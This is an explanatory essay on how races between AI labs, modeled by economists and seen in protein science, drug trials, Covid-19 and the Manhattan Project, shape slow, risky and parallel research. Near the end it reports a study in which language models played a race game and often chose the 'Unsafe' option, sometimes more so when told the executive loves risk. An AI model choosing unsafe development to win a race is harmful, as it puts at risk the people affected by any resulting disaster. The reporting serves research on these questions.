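A simplified numerical example shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose that a piece of work reaches 63 percent of its potential quality after one year and 86 percent after two, with each further year adding less. Its value to the researcher is its quality, discounted for delay and for the risk of losing the race. The researcher should continue as long as quality is growing, in percentage terms, faster than *r* + *d*, the sum of the discount rate and the rival's arrival rate. With no rival and an annual discount rate of 0.1, the researcher should publish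 after about 2.4 years, at 91 percent of potential quality. With a rival whose arrival rate is 1 per year, and no credit for coming second, the researcher should publish after just under eight months, at 48 percent.

In the full model, both researchers are deciding how long to wait, so the risk of waiting depends on how long each expects the other to wait. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that this has exactly one stable outcome when the two researchers are equally placed. They also find that improving researchers' ability to have ideas and improving their ability to develop them have contrasting effects on quality. A likely reason is that researchers who get ideas easily are a greater threat to their rivals, while those who develop ideas quickly can do better work before the risk grows. If AI tools make it easier to have ideas but no easier to check them, the quality of labs' finished work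 could fall.

A lab with a newly trained model faces a similar decision about how long to keep testing it before release.

### Protein structures

Hopenhayn and Squintani, who also modeled this "fear of pre-emption", noted that no systematic study had measured how much it mattered. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams there clearly have to choose between speed and care. They can spend longer growing better crystals of the protein or adjusting their model to fit the data, but at some point they have to decide that the result is good enough.

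The field also keeps unusually good records. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, which held nearly 150,000 by the end of the period Hill and Stein studied. The bank scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can show. Hill and Stein also estimated how promising each project had looked before it began, using facts known at that point to predict how often other scientists would cite the result.

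Projects at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th percentile, an increase of 60 percent. Teams finished the more promising projects over two months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Promising proteins may be harder to work on, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why their structures are lower in quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity and found little change. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists aim to cover many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall equally in both groups as proteins become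 more promising, but it fell more steeply among the scientists who were competing to publish.

The most direct evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed a project faced. Those who believed there was more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These are survey answers rather than observed behavior, but they agree with the protein data, and because the variation was random, differences in project difficulty can't explain the result.

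The race had this effect even though losing was far from disastrous. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish than the winners, though they got less attention. The runner-up share was therefore well above 0. In the worked example, a high *s* protects exploration completely because the lab makes a yes-or-no choice and *s* stays above the point where the answer changes. But a project's length can shrink gradually, so even a modest reward for being first may shorten it by a few weeks. A belief in decisive advantage might therefore lead a lab to cut careful work well before it cancels a whole line of research.

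The most valuable problems attracted more teams, and those teams hurried, but none of this shows that scientists avoid slow topics. Other scientists later recovered much of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at a typical cost of $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that science has spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing teams had rushed. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time. Other teams could make these repairs because the structures were public, but research inside an AI lab often is not.

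### Cancer drugs and Covid-19

Drug companies seem to avoid slow projects. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compared research on different stages of cancer. Trials usually have to run until researchers can see whether a drug helps patients live longer. That takes fairly little time for late-stage cancer, much longer for early-stage cancer, and longer still for drugs meant to prevent the disease. Among these projects, which had similar aims, Budish and colleagues found less private investment where the wait was longer.

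But Budish and colleagues explain the pattern by companies' excessive impatience and the fixed length of patents, rather than by a race. If a patent lasts 20 years from filing, a drug that takes five years to reach the market has 15 years of protected sales, and one that takes 15 years has only five. Delay reduces what the company can earn from the drug, much as it reduces a lab's expected prize in a race. The study is good evidence that companies move money away from slow research when waiting reduces their reward. It also shows that they can do so without fearing a rival, so a lab that neglects slow research need not believe in decisive advantage.

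Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, tried to separate the effect of racing from other causes. In their model, firms choose between a valuable but slow project and a quicker, less valuable one. Each extra competitor makes the quick project more attractive, because a firm that stays with the slow one is less likely to finish anything first. If a larger reward attracts enough new competitors, it can therefore slow the more valuable project.

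Bryan and colleagues applied the model to the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before large government subsidies could much affect companies' choices. Vaccines were the slow and valuable project, and treatments were the quick one. They estimate that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines if someone had assigned firms to projects for the greatest benefit to society. Most of that gap arose because a company earns only part of what a vaccine is worth to society. Of the 74 percent gap, 10.2 percent remains when the model lets companies earn the full value of what they invent, and Bryan and colleagues attribute that remainder to racing. The estimate depends on their model of what firms would otherwise have done, but it suggests that racing drew some companies away from slow research and that other incentives mattered considerably more.

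## Why a race can favour risky research

A race discourages slow research, but it can make research with uncertain results more attractive. When only the winner earns anything, a lab that finishes a day late earns no more than one whose project failed completely. A lab that expects to lose narrowly therefore has little to lose by gambling. It has a reason to prefer projects with higher variance, meaning a wider spread of possible results, and may even choose one that is worse on average if it has some chance of an exceptional result.

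### A leader and a laggard

Suppose two AI labs have time for one more round of research before customers choose between their models. The leader's model scores 12 for quality and the laggard's scores 8. Each lab can do safe research, which adds 5 points, or risky research, which adds 12 points with probability 1/3 and otherwise adds nothing. The risky research takes no longer than safe research, but it adds only 4 points on average.

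If each lab's payoff is proportional to the quality of its model, both should play safe, and they will finish at 17 and 13. If every customer buys the better model, only first place pays, and each lab cares only about its chance of finishing ahead. The leader's chance of winning depends on what both labs do:

| | Laggard plays safe | Laggard gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays safe | 100% | 67% |
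| Leader gambles | 33% | 78% |

No pair of choices in the table is stable. If both labs play safe, the laggard is certain to lose, so it should gamble. The leader should then gamble too, because a success would take it to 24, which the laggard cannot beat. But against a leader that gambles, the laggard should play safe and hope that the gamble fails, and the leader should then go back to playing safe. The only stable outcome is for each lab to choose at random, with the laggard gambling with probability 6/7 and the leader with probability 3/7. The leader then wins 5/7 of the time.

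This can happen even if the contest isn't strictly winner-take-all, as long as the second-place lab gets the same reward however far behind it finishes. If that reward were a fixed 30 percent of the prize, both labs would still care only about finishing ahead, and they would gamble just as often.

In most markets, a lab would earn something for quality as well as for finishing ahead. Suppose each lab earns 1 for every point of quality, plus a bonus for finishing ahead. If the bonus is less than 3, both labs should play safe. If it is between 3 and 9, only the laggard should gamble. The leader has a reason to gamble only when the bonus is above 9. A belief in decisive advantage is, in effect, a belief that the bonus is large. As that belief grows stronger, the laggard should be the first to change its research, and the leader may not change at all.

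### Too much risk or too little?

The gambling in this example can be useful if society cares only about the better of the two models. If both labs play safe, the better model has a quality of 17. If only the laggard gambles, the average is 18, because the laggard reaches 20 a third of the time and society still has the leader's 17 the rest of the time. With the probabilities of gambling that the two labs actually choose, the average is about 17.8. The race therefore produces a better result than if both labs played safe, but with slightly more gambling than society would want.

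In the 1980s, economists disagreed about whether competing firms take more risk in research than is good for society. Whether a race makes firms take more risk than they would without rivals is a slightly different question, and it can have a different answer.

The dispute goes back to a 1980 article by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, which later writers took as arguing that firms in a patent race choose research that is too safe. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found no general answer. In their winner-take-all model, the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk society would want depends on how much the firms dislike risk and on the skewness of the discovery dates, which is whether the possible dates stretch further toward the early or late side.

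Skewness matters in a race. Suppose that a rival will finish in five years and your safe project would take six. One risky alternative has a 10 percent chance of finishing in a year and a half, and otherwise takes six and a half years. Another has a 90 percent chance of finishing in five and a half years, and otherwise takes ten and a half. Both alternatives take six years on average, but only the first can finish before the rival.

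De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, studied projects that are as likely to finish early by a given amount as to finish late by the same amount. Contradicting Dasgupta and Stiglitz, they showed that with such projects, firms in a winner-take-all race never choose safer research than society would want, and may choose riskier research.

Dasgupta himself then came down on the side of too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, assume that only the best result is of any use to society, since nobody needs the second-best way of making a product. They also assume that the winner collects everything its result is worth. Firms then choose projects with too wide a spread of results, provided that very good results are not too rare. (Precisely, as quality *x* rises, its probability density has to fall more slowly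 than 1/*x*.)

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a firm whose project will produce a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose the same kind of project or one that produces a quality between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5, so a firm with no competitor would be indifferent between them. In the race, the wider project raises the rival's expected winnings from 2.33 to 2.61, a gain of 0.28. It also raises the expected quality of the better result from 4.67 to 4.89, so society gains 0.22. The other 0.06 comes out of the first firm's expected winnings, which the rival has no reason to consider. If the wider project cost 0.25 more than the narrower one, the rival would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

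Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model of firms competing to develop new products. He found that competition leads firms to take too little risk, which agrees with conventional wisdom but contradicts much of the earlier theory. He attributes this to variation in the gap between what research is worth to a firm and what it is worth to society. Dasgupta and Maskin's model has no such gap in the winner's reward, because the winner collects the full value of its result.

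The result can reverse if the winner cannot collect the full value of its discovery. Suppose the winner in Dasgupta and Maskin's example can never collect more than 5, perhaps because competitors quickly copy anything better. The wider project is still worth 0.22 more to society than the narrower one, but only 0.11 more to the firm that chooses it. If it cost 0.15 more, the firm would turn it down even though it would benefit society overall.

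| | Firm's gain from the wider project, no rival | Firm's gain, in the race | Society's gain, in the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner collects the full value | 0 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Winner collects at most 5 | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

In both rows, the race makes the wider project more attractive to the firm by 0.28. So Cabral could be right that competing firms are too cautious, even if the race has made them less cautious. The effect of the race is more useful than the comparison with society's ideal for predicting what a lab will fund.

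AI labs also disagree about how much of a breakthrough's value the winner keeps. A lab that expects a decisive advantage expects to keep nearly all of that value, so its position is like the first row. A lab that expects competitors to copy any breakthrough within three months is closer to the second row, and has less reason to fund risky research.

Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competing firms choose projects that are too similar, so several of them too often make the same discovery. When a firm tries something unusual, its rival is more likely to succeed if the firm fails. Society benefits from that, but the firm doesn't. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee had found that neither firms nor society care about similarity for its own sake. The difference may come from Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that unusual projects cost more, which gives firms a reason to choose similar ones. If Dasgupta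 and Maskin are right, a race could lead labs to make bolder bets, such as training an enormous language model, without leading them to try different approaches.

### Raising the value of first place

In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) model how risk-taking changes as winning becomes more valuable. Each scientist chooses one project, and projects that are less likely to succeed produce more valuable results if they do. A limited number of prizes, such as faculty jobs, go to the scientists with the most valuable results.

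If there were enough prizes for every scientist, each would choose a project that was certain to work. When there are fewer prizes than scientists, anyone who picks a slightly riskier project than the others takes on almost no extra risk and will outrank them if it succeeds. Everyone has the same incentive, so the whole group moves toward riskier projects. In a large field with prizes for a quarter of the scientists, they all end up choosing projects with a 25 percent chance of success.

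Even one competitor changes how much risk a scientist takes. With two scientists and one prize, Gross and Bergstrom's equations give no single stable level of risk, so each scientist has to choose at random, as the two labs did. The chosen projects have a 41 to 100 percent chance of success, and half the time the chance is below 54 percent.

Established scientists can stay out of such contests. In another version of the model, any successful result earns a reward of 1 in an ordinary journal, and an elite journal pays a premium on top of that but has room for only a quarter of the field. The outcome depends on the premium:

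- At a premium of 1, half the scientists aim for the elite journal with projects that have a 50 percent chance of success. The other half choose projects that are certain to work.
- At a premium of 2, three-quarters aim for the elite journal, and their projects have a 33 percent chance.
- At a premium of 3 or more, everyone aims for it, and the chance is 25 percent.

A stronger belief in decisive advantage is like a higher premium for finishing first. More labs would join the race, and those already in it would take bigger risks. Labs that didn't share the belief might settle for an ordinary business and do predictable work.

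The model leaves out time, so a project with a 25 percent chance of success takes no longer than a certain one. It therefore supports only the claim that competition favours uncertain projects when nobody has to wait for the result. New paradigms are usually slow as well as uncertain, and in the earlier example of the one-year test, the loss from waiting was the deciding factor.

Gross and Bergstrom's scientists also have only one project each. A lab with hundreds of projects can take a large gamble with a small part of its compute and still get fairly predictable results overall.

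### Ahead and behind

The laggard in the example gambled twice as often as the leader. Economists have found the same tendency in longer races, where firms can keep changing strategy. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral compares this to the idea in sports that a trailing team has nothing to lose.

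In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, Cabral and Anderson isolate the effect by letting two firms change the variance of their progress but not its average. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when they are close together, and one of them soon pulls away. A close race could thus create a dominant lab even if neither lab began with a lasting advantage, because both took risks and one was lucky.

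*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds the option to quit. Two firms pay a running cost to stay in a winner-take-all race, and whichever is ahead has a constant chance of winning at any moment. Liu finds that the follower always chooses the risky option for as long as it stays in, however poor that option is on average. If it played safe, the leader could do the same and keep its lead until it won, so the follower would be paying to stay in a race it was bound to lose.

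A follower that falls too far behind quits. In the one-round example, a follower starting at 4 instead of 8 would reach only 16 if its gamble succeeded, and a leader that played safe would still beat it. Liu's follower can wait longer for its luck to change, but not indefinitely, because waiting costs money. It holds out longer for a larger prize. In the version of the model where the risky option is good enough for both firms to want it, if the prize becomes five times larger, so that the leader's expected winnings rise from twice its running costs to ten times, the follower will tolerate a gap about 2.8 times as wide before it quits.

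The leader always avoids a gamble that is worse on average than safe research, and always takes one that is much better. If the gamble is only slightly better, the leader takes it when the follower is close to quitting, because a success would then end the contest and a failure would still leave the leader well ahead.

A prize for second place keeps the follower in the race, because a firm that quits gets nothing. Liu finds that someone who has a fixed amount of prize money and wants the invention as soon as possible should give it all to the winner only if the total is small. With more money, splitting it almost equally is better, since both firms then keep working until one succeeds. A low runner-up share could therefore lead a trailing lab to take more risks while it still thinks it can catch up, but also to quit the race sooner, which might end its exploratory research.

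A lab that is far behind may also be more willing to do slow research. Suppose its established line has no chance of winning, its rivals have a combined arrival rate of 1 a year, and a new idea would take a year to try and has a one-in-three chance of working. If success would win the race at once, trying the idea gives the lab a 12 percent chance of winning. A quicker gamble would be better, but this one still improves the lab's chances, whereas a leader with good prospects on its established line would not have the same reason to wait a year.

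These models measure risk by how widely results vary. A laggard may also want to pursue different research from the leader, even if that research is no riskier. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), two firms repeatedly choose between two research paths. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together, and the gap between them cannot change. The leader wants to keep its lead, so it tries to copy the laggard, while the laggard tries to choose the other path.

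Suppose one path succeeds half the time and the other 45 percent of the time. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the laggard has a 22.5 percent chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 27.5 percent chance of falling another step behind. But following the leader would give it no chance of catching up. In Cabral's model, both firms vary their choices, but the laggard is more likely to take the inferior path, so the gap tends to grow.

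Of these models, Cabral's is the closest to a struggling lab that bets on a new paradigm, but in it both firms take the same path if that path is much better than the other. Liu's follower would accept any gamble, however poor, because it earns nothing unless it gets ahead, whereas Cabral's laggard earns something in every period and can still lose by falling further behind. So a trailing lab with a reasonable business should consider a new paradigm only if it looks nearly as promising as large language models, while a lab whose investors would accept only first place might try almost anything.

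Cabral doubts that his result would hold with more than two firms, and he compares this to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can protect its lead by copying the other boat's every move, but it can't copy several boats at once. There are more than two leading AI labs, so a lab that was ahead could not protect its lead simply by copying its rivals.

A firm's market position affects how much it spends on research, as well as how risky that research is. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a company that already dominates a market has the stronger incentive to invent the next product, since it would lose its monopoly if someone else did. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that this depends on knowing when the invention will arrive. If the date is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than its challenger, and the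 challenger is more likely to get the patent. This is because the incumbent earns money from its existing product until somebody succeeds, so by hurrying it partly replaces its own profits, while the challenger has no such profits to replace.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches the opposite result about spending. In its two-stage model, the leader invests more than the follower. But the leader is the firm further along in its research, which need not be the firm with the existing product. One AI lab could easily earn the most from language models while another is closer to whatever replaces them. As in Cabral and Liu, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier project.

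### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like this. It paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more, with payoffs of 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

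The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. Players who finished first or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

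Unsafe development in this game always produces faster progress, and the only uncertainty is whether a disaster will follow. A lab that skipped its safety tests would be making this kind of choice, but a lab that funded exploratory research, such as a bet on a new paradigm, would risk making no progress at all. The experiment can therefore show whether players who fall behind become more willing to take risks, but not whether they would fund such research.

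Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group later to test a prediction of their model.

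The lack of a difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups is surprising, because the expected earnings from playing Unsafe were very different. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe can expect to earn 59 in a nine-round race. A player who always plays Unsafe can expect about 109 if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 49 if it is 60 percent and 12 if it is 90 percent. Even in the 90 percent group, players often chose Unsafe.

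The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in 2,888 decisions by 338 players was imitation. In their full models, a player had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The evidence for that second finding is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depends on whether each player's first choice is included. A result this strong would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time with the first choice (*p* = 0.048) and 11 percent without it. The finding also applies to rounds in which both players had just chosen Safe. In the analysis that includes first choices, each step of lead in those rounds reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. Among players who had just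 chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates imply that being ahead made Unsafe slightly more likely.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than catching up to choose Unsafe. Only players who finished first or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the higher payment for Unsafe in every round at no risk. Real labs don't have this protection, since a lab in second place can still cause or suffer a disaster.

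Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the seven models they compared with people chose Unsafe between 17 and 83 percent of the time, while the human players chose it 56 percent of the time. They also ran races with three to five players, in which a single sentence in the instructions could change the effect of falling behind. By default, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

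The models may not have understood the game well enough for this to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

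## One crowded approach or many parallel ones

A line of research can survive as long as one lab keeps working on it. The effect of a race on exploratory research therefore depends on how labs spread across the possible lines, as well as on what each lab would do alone. If every lab picks the line that looks best, they may all pick the same one.

### Crowding into the best line

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who choose among problems of different value. A problem is more likely to be solved when more researchers work on it, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Everyone working on a problem has the same chance of solving it first, so each can expect an equal share of its value. In the model, too many researchers join the most rewarding problems, because newcomers consider the share they will get but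 ignore that part of it is taken from the researchers already there.

Suppose three labs each choose one of two lines of research, A or B. A is worth 12 and B is worth 5, and labs that choose the same line split its value equally. Two labs choose A and get 6 each. The third gets 5 by choosing B, since it would get only 4 if it joined the others on A.

Now suppose the labs come to believe that winning on A would be decisive, which makes A worth 30. The third lab can get 10 by joining A instead of 5 from B, so all three work on A. The third lab gains 5 by moving, but the other two lose 5 each. Together the labs lose 5, the value of B, because nobody works on it anymore.

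The labs abandon B once A is worth more than three times as much as B, which here means more than 15. Only this ratio matters, so if the belief raised both values by the same factor, to 30 and 12.5, the third lab would stay on B.

The example assumes a winner-take-all contest on each line, with every lab equally likely to win. If later finishers on A also got something, A would attract more labs. Suppose A is worth 12 to the first lab to finish and the runner-up share *s* is 0.3. Three labs on A would then expect 6.4 each, so all of them would choose A. When *s* falls to 0, one lab moves to B. A belief in decisive advantage can therefore affect B in two opposite ways. It raises the value of winning on A, which draws labs away from B, but it also lowers what labs expect to get if they lose on A, which gives them a reason to choose B.

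The example also exaggerates the waste, because it treats a second or third lab on A as adding nothing. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's main model, extra researchers bring the discovery forward. Suppose the three labs can divide their researchers freely between the two lines, one lab's worth of researchers has an arrival rate of 0.1 a year, and the discount rate is also 0.1. The model then gives these shares of researchers on A:

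| Value of A (B is worth 5) | What researchers choose | Best for society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 84% | 68% |
| 30 | 100% | 85% |

If A really becomes more valuable, society should also want more people working on it, though not everyone. But if the belief is false and A is still worth 12, 32 percent of researchers should be working on B, and none are. The same is true if the belief is correct but the extra 18 comes from the losing labs, because society gains nothing when one lab drives its rivals out of business and takes their profits.

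Competition also makes researchers tackle the best problems too soon. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers, one problem worth 3 and another worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in a given period, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. If there is only one period, society does equally well whether they work together on the more valuable problem or take one each. With two periods, they should start by taking one each, since they can return to the more valuable problem later if it remains unsolved. But competing researchers both start on the more valuable problem, because each fears that the other will solve it first.

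The gain from splitting up in that example is only about 2 percent. In a separate calculation with many problems of different value, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best division of researchers would produce up to about 20 percent more value than the division they choose themselves. The bias disappears if extra researchers never get in one another's way and can switch problems without any loss. Everyone then works on the most valuable problem until someone solves it, and they all move on to the next, which is also best for society.

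Researchers crowd into easy problems as well as valuable ones. If two problems are worth the same, too many people choose the easier one. Labs could therefore crowd into an established line of research even if an exploratory one offered an equal reward.

### Several routes to one prize

So far, A and B have been separate problems with separate rewards. Hopenhayn and Squintani distinguish this case from a choice among several ways of reaching the same innovation. Supporters of a new paradigm usually hope it will lead to the same advanced AI that other labs are trying to build with language models. If it can, a belief that raises the value of getting there first raises the value of both routes.

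Suppose three labs are racing for one prize, and A and B are two routes to it that take equally long. Each route may or may not work, and whether one works has no bearing on the other. If a route works, every lab on it succeeds, and all the labs that succeed are equally likely to be first. With all three labs on A, one of them should switch to B if B's chance of working is at least this high:

| Chance that A works | Winner-take-all | Runner-up gets half the prize |
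| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 86% |

These figures depend on the runner-up's share of the prize, not on the prize's size. Labs are more willing to spread out when the winner takes everything, because a lab that succeeds on A will probably lose to one of the other two labs there, while a lab that succeeds on B wins outright if A fails.

How sure the labs are of A matters even more. If they give it a 90 percent chance, a lab on B will probably face two successful rivals even if its own route works, so B has to be nearly as promising as A. If they give A only a 50 percent chance, a route that is half as likely to work is worth trying. A belief in decisive advantage should therefore do little to make labs abandon alternatives to language models unless they are also confident that language models will be enough. (If B is slower than A, its chance of working has to be higher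 than in the table.)

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms can pursue any number of approaches at once. Exactly one approach will succeed, each is equally likely to be the right one, and they differ only in cost. Every firm that invested in the right approach gets the innovation, and firms without it can no longer compete. Cheaper approaches are attractive, but a firm that succeeds with one will probably have to share the market. In equilibrium, fewer firms develop the more expensive approaches.

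Letina finds that more intense competition, which he defines as anything that lowers firms' profits, increases the variety of approaches and reduces duplication. To see why, suppose there are two firms and ten approaches. A firm earns 100 if only it has the innovation, 40 if both firms have it, and 30 from its old products if neither does.

Suppose an approach has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If only one firm works on it, success raises that firm's earnings from 30 to 100, so the firm will pay up to 7 to develop it. A second firm that joins earns 40 instead of nothing if the approach succeeds, so it will pay up to 4. Both firms therefore develop every approach that costs less than 4, and only one develops those that cost between 4 and 7. If a price war cuts the 40 to 15 and the 30 to 10, a single firm will pay up to 9 and a second firm only up to 1.5, so the firms try more approaches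 and copy each other less.

In the same model, a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Letina's motivating case is the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have left the Defense Department with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. The main worry was having fewer approaches to innovation, since the Defense Department paid for most of the research anyway.

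Letina's result and Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competing firms choose projects that are too similar can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Letina also finds that a large class of markets produces less variety than would be best for society, and that more intense competition reduces this shortfall but doesn't remove it.

The main version of the model gives firms unlimited budgets, so a firm can take up a new approach without dropping another. But an AI lab has to take compute from something else to try a new approach. Letina reports that his results generally keep the same structure when budgets are limited, but a tight budget would still lead a lab to try fewer approaches.

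Competition can also produce too much variety. In *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) model two firms with two routes to the same cost saving, where the first firm to succeed on a route can patent it. Suppose a firm with no successful rival earns 100, but two successful firms earn only 30 each. A firm that expects to succeed on route A would pay up to 70 to take route B as well, just to keep its rival off it, while the rival would gain only 30 from succeeding on B. The firm's work on B is wasted from society's point of view, because having both routes doesn't reduce production costs any further.

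This motive depends on being able to exclude others from a route. Farrell and colleagues note that a trade secret doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery and using it. AI labs keep much of their progress secret, so they would usually gain little by occupying a route early. But Farrell and colleagues add that a firm can also expand its work on a route to raise the price of something its rivals need, such as trained researchers. An AI lab could hire most of the experts in a promising new paradigm for this reason, even if it never intended to use their work.

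### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the strongest historical case of a race that led to more approaches instead of fewer. In early 1942 nobody knew the best way to make fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that explodes in an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* lists three methods of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, as well as a plan to make plutonium in a reactor. A review in May found that no approach was clearly ahead of the others.

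In *Conant & the Bomb*, Hershberg describes how James Conant, the project's main scientific adviser, had to choose between spending hundreds of millions of dollars on all four methods and picking one at the risk of ending up with no bomb. Conant thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. If possession of the bomb would decide the war, he wrote, "three months' delay might be fatal". If the bomb would only supplement other weapons, there was much less need for haste or for "betting heavily". He recommended continuing with all four, and President Roosevelt approved the plan in June after asking whether there was enough money.

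Conant's memo links a belief in decisive advantage to a research budget unusually directly. He wrote that the case for paying for every method depended on how decisive the bomb would be. He also told his superior, Vannevar Bush, that scientists whose methods he rejected might complain publicly, but Hershberg describes the fear of Germany as the main argument. That fear was exaggerated. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Germany's political commitment to a bomb was only moderate, and no other country's came close to that of the United States.

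Conant also explained why he would not choose among the methods. In a letter quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), he wrote that five looked equally promising, but he expected unforeseen delays to make some of them six months or a year slower than others, so dropping two or three might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

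A simple calculation supports him. If each method is equally likely to suffer any delay from 0 to 12 months, and the delays are independent, a single method will be six months late on average. The fastest of two will average four months late, and the fastest of five will average two. If a three-month delay could lose the war, the extra methods were worth a great deal. But they were expensive. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) puts the expected cost in May 1942 at about $100 million for each of five methods.

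### How many routes are worth paying for

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make the most sense when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

Scherer restates an example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the aircraft takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best, or, as Scherer suggests, build as many as three, one at a time, and stop at the first good one.

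| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month adds $1 million | Cost if each month adds $3 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million | $264 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million | $240 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million | $230 million |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million | $228 million |
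| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million | $277 million |

If time doesn't matter, building prototypes one after another is cheapest. If each month of delay costs $1 million, it is best to build three at once, and if it costs $3 million, it is best to build four. A race increases the cost of delay, so it should make a developer try more designs at once. But each extra prototype saves less time than the one before, and tripling the cost of delay from $1 million to $3 million a month adds only one prototype.

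The example also shows that hurrying limits what a developer can learn, since someone who builds prototypes one at a time can learn from each before starting the next. Lenfle notes Nelson's advice that a developer with plenty of time should do more background research before developing anything. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders would probably have done this if they had not been in a hurry. The race led them to try more approaches but gave them less time to understand each one.

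### What the parallel routes achieved

The extra methods were useful for more than letting the project pick the best one. Lenfle describes a crisis in 1944, when no method had enriched uranium enough and the favored bomb design turned out not to work with plutonium. That design fired one piece of fissile material into another, and in plutonium the chain reaction would have started before the pieces met.

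Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, had kept a small group working on a backup design that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. Within two weeks he reorganized the laboratory around it. The project also revived a uranium enrichment method that it had rejected at the start, and fed its output into two other enrichment methods. Ord reports that the project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other.

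Lenfle criticizes earlier writers, including Nelson, for treating parallel research as a way of picking one winner from a fixed list. The Manhattan Project moved people from one approach to another, added an approach late and combined several that had begun as competitors. A backup is therefore more valuable than Nelson's calculation suggests, because part of it may be useful even if another approach is chosen.

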